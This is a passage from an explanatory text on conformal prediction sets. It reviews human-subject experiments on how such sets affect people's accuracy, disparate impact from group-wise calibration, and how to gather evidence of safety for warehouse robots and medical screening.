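- She could use the set to check her own judgement, sharing 95% between its two members in proportion to her initial beliefs. This gives psoriasis 63%, melanoma 32% and eczema 5%.
- She could rule out eczema and treat the other two as equally likely.
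- She could choose the action with the least bad outcome in the worst case, which probably means referring the patient to a specialist.

The second and third strategies can be worse than ignoring the set, depending on the setting. The doctor may also have information the model lacks, such as a family history of melanoma. Even a calibrated probability can then mislead her if she trusts it over what she knows.

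*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One always recognises the correct label if the set contains it, so this user's accuracy equals the coverage. The other picks a label from the set at random. If coverage were 90% and every set had three labels, the first user would be right 90% of the time and the second 30%.

### Experiments with people

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top-three lists.

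Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with top-three lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, and more accurate than those without help by 0.8 to 1.0. They weren't consistently faster. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists. When the researchers made the conformal sets slightly larger, from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

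On the emotion task, the sets omitted the correct label about 8% of the time (about 92% coverage), while the participants were wrong 41% of the time. At least four-fifths of their errors therefore occurred when the correct label was in the set. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, more often than the participants were with its help. The model alone was also more accurate than assisted participants on the Wikipedia task, but not on the photographs.

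Jessica Hullman describes an experiment from her lab in which people labelled images with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten answers, or with a conformal set calibrated for 95% coverage. On images like those in the training data, the sets offered little advantage over the other two kinds of help and made people less accurate on some types of image. On distorted images, people did slightly better with the sets, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. Some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set before looking closely at the image.

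Calibrating each group separately, which protects small groups from low coverage, can make the benefits to people less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 people, who identified occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. The researchers grouped the photographs by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by gender.

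For photographs of younger people, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% compared with no prediction set, and for photographs of older people by 8%. With separate calibration, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people, although the fall was not statistically significant. The table gives the ratio of the largest group improvement to the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

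| Task | Ordinary sets | Separately calibrated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations from photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations from biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotions from voices | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The likely reason is set size. The procedure has to add labels to a hard group's sets to give it the same coverage as an easy group, and people find large sets less helpful. On the photographs, separate calibration reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but widened the gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead. This may suit a tool that advises people, but a robot that acts on its own prediction regions still needs adequate coverage in every group of dangerous cases.

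All these experiments measured accuracy on tasks where errors hurt nobody. Hullman and colleagues object to accuracy as a measure of good decisions, because a sensible decision can turn out wrong and some errors are much worse than others. If a doctor refers ten patients with suspicious moles and nine of the moles turn out to be benign, all ten referrals may still have been the right decision.

### Misses that hurt nobody

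Gaps in coverage can also suggest more danger than there is. In the voice experiment, coverage under ordinary sets differed by about four percentage points between male and female speakers, yet participants' accuracy improved almost equally for both groups. In the warehouse, too, most misses are harmless.

Taking this into account can greatly reduce the data needed. The warehouse company's target was one strike per ten million trips. If at most one miss in 1,000 leads to a strike, and strikes happen only after misses, the company can accept a miss on one trip in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 recorded trips, instead of the 30 million needed to test for strikes directly.

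The company must also support the figure of one strike per 1,000 misses, which takes about 3,000 misses without a strike. At the permitted miss rate, it would need 30 million trips to observe that many. But as with the camera failures, it can stage realistic misses by giving the planner wrong predictions and moving a mannequin through the robot's route.

For a medical system, the equivalent evidence is a trial with the doctors who will use it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for retinal disease screening, and one model's original prediction sets had extremely low coverage. Conformal calibration brought coverage close to the target without correcting the model's probabilities, and the paper warns that coverage near the target "alone does not establish clinical utility". A trial would randomly assign cases to doctors with and without the sets, follow the patients, weight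 the outcomes by severity and include the cases the system handed over.

The researchers should also record whether each set contained the true diagnosis, so that they can separate the two terms in the formula for harm. Suppose doctors use sets with 90% coverage to help diagnose 1,000 patients. Of the 100 patients whose sets omit the true diagnosis, 10 come to harm, and so do 45 of the other 900. If the hospital raised coverage to 100% and the rate of harm among covered patients stayed at 5%, the number of patients harmed would fall only from 55 to 50.
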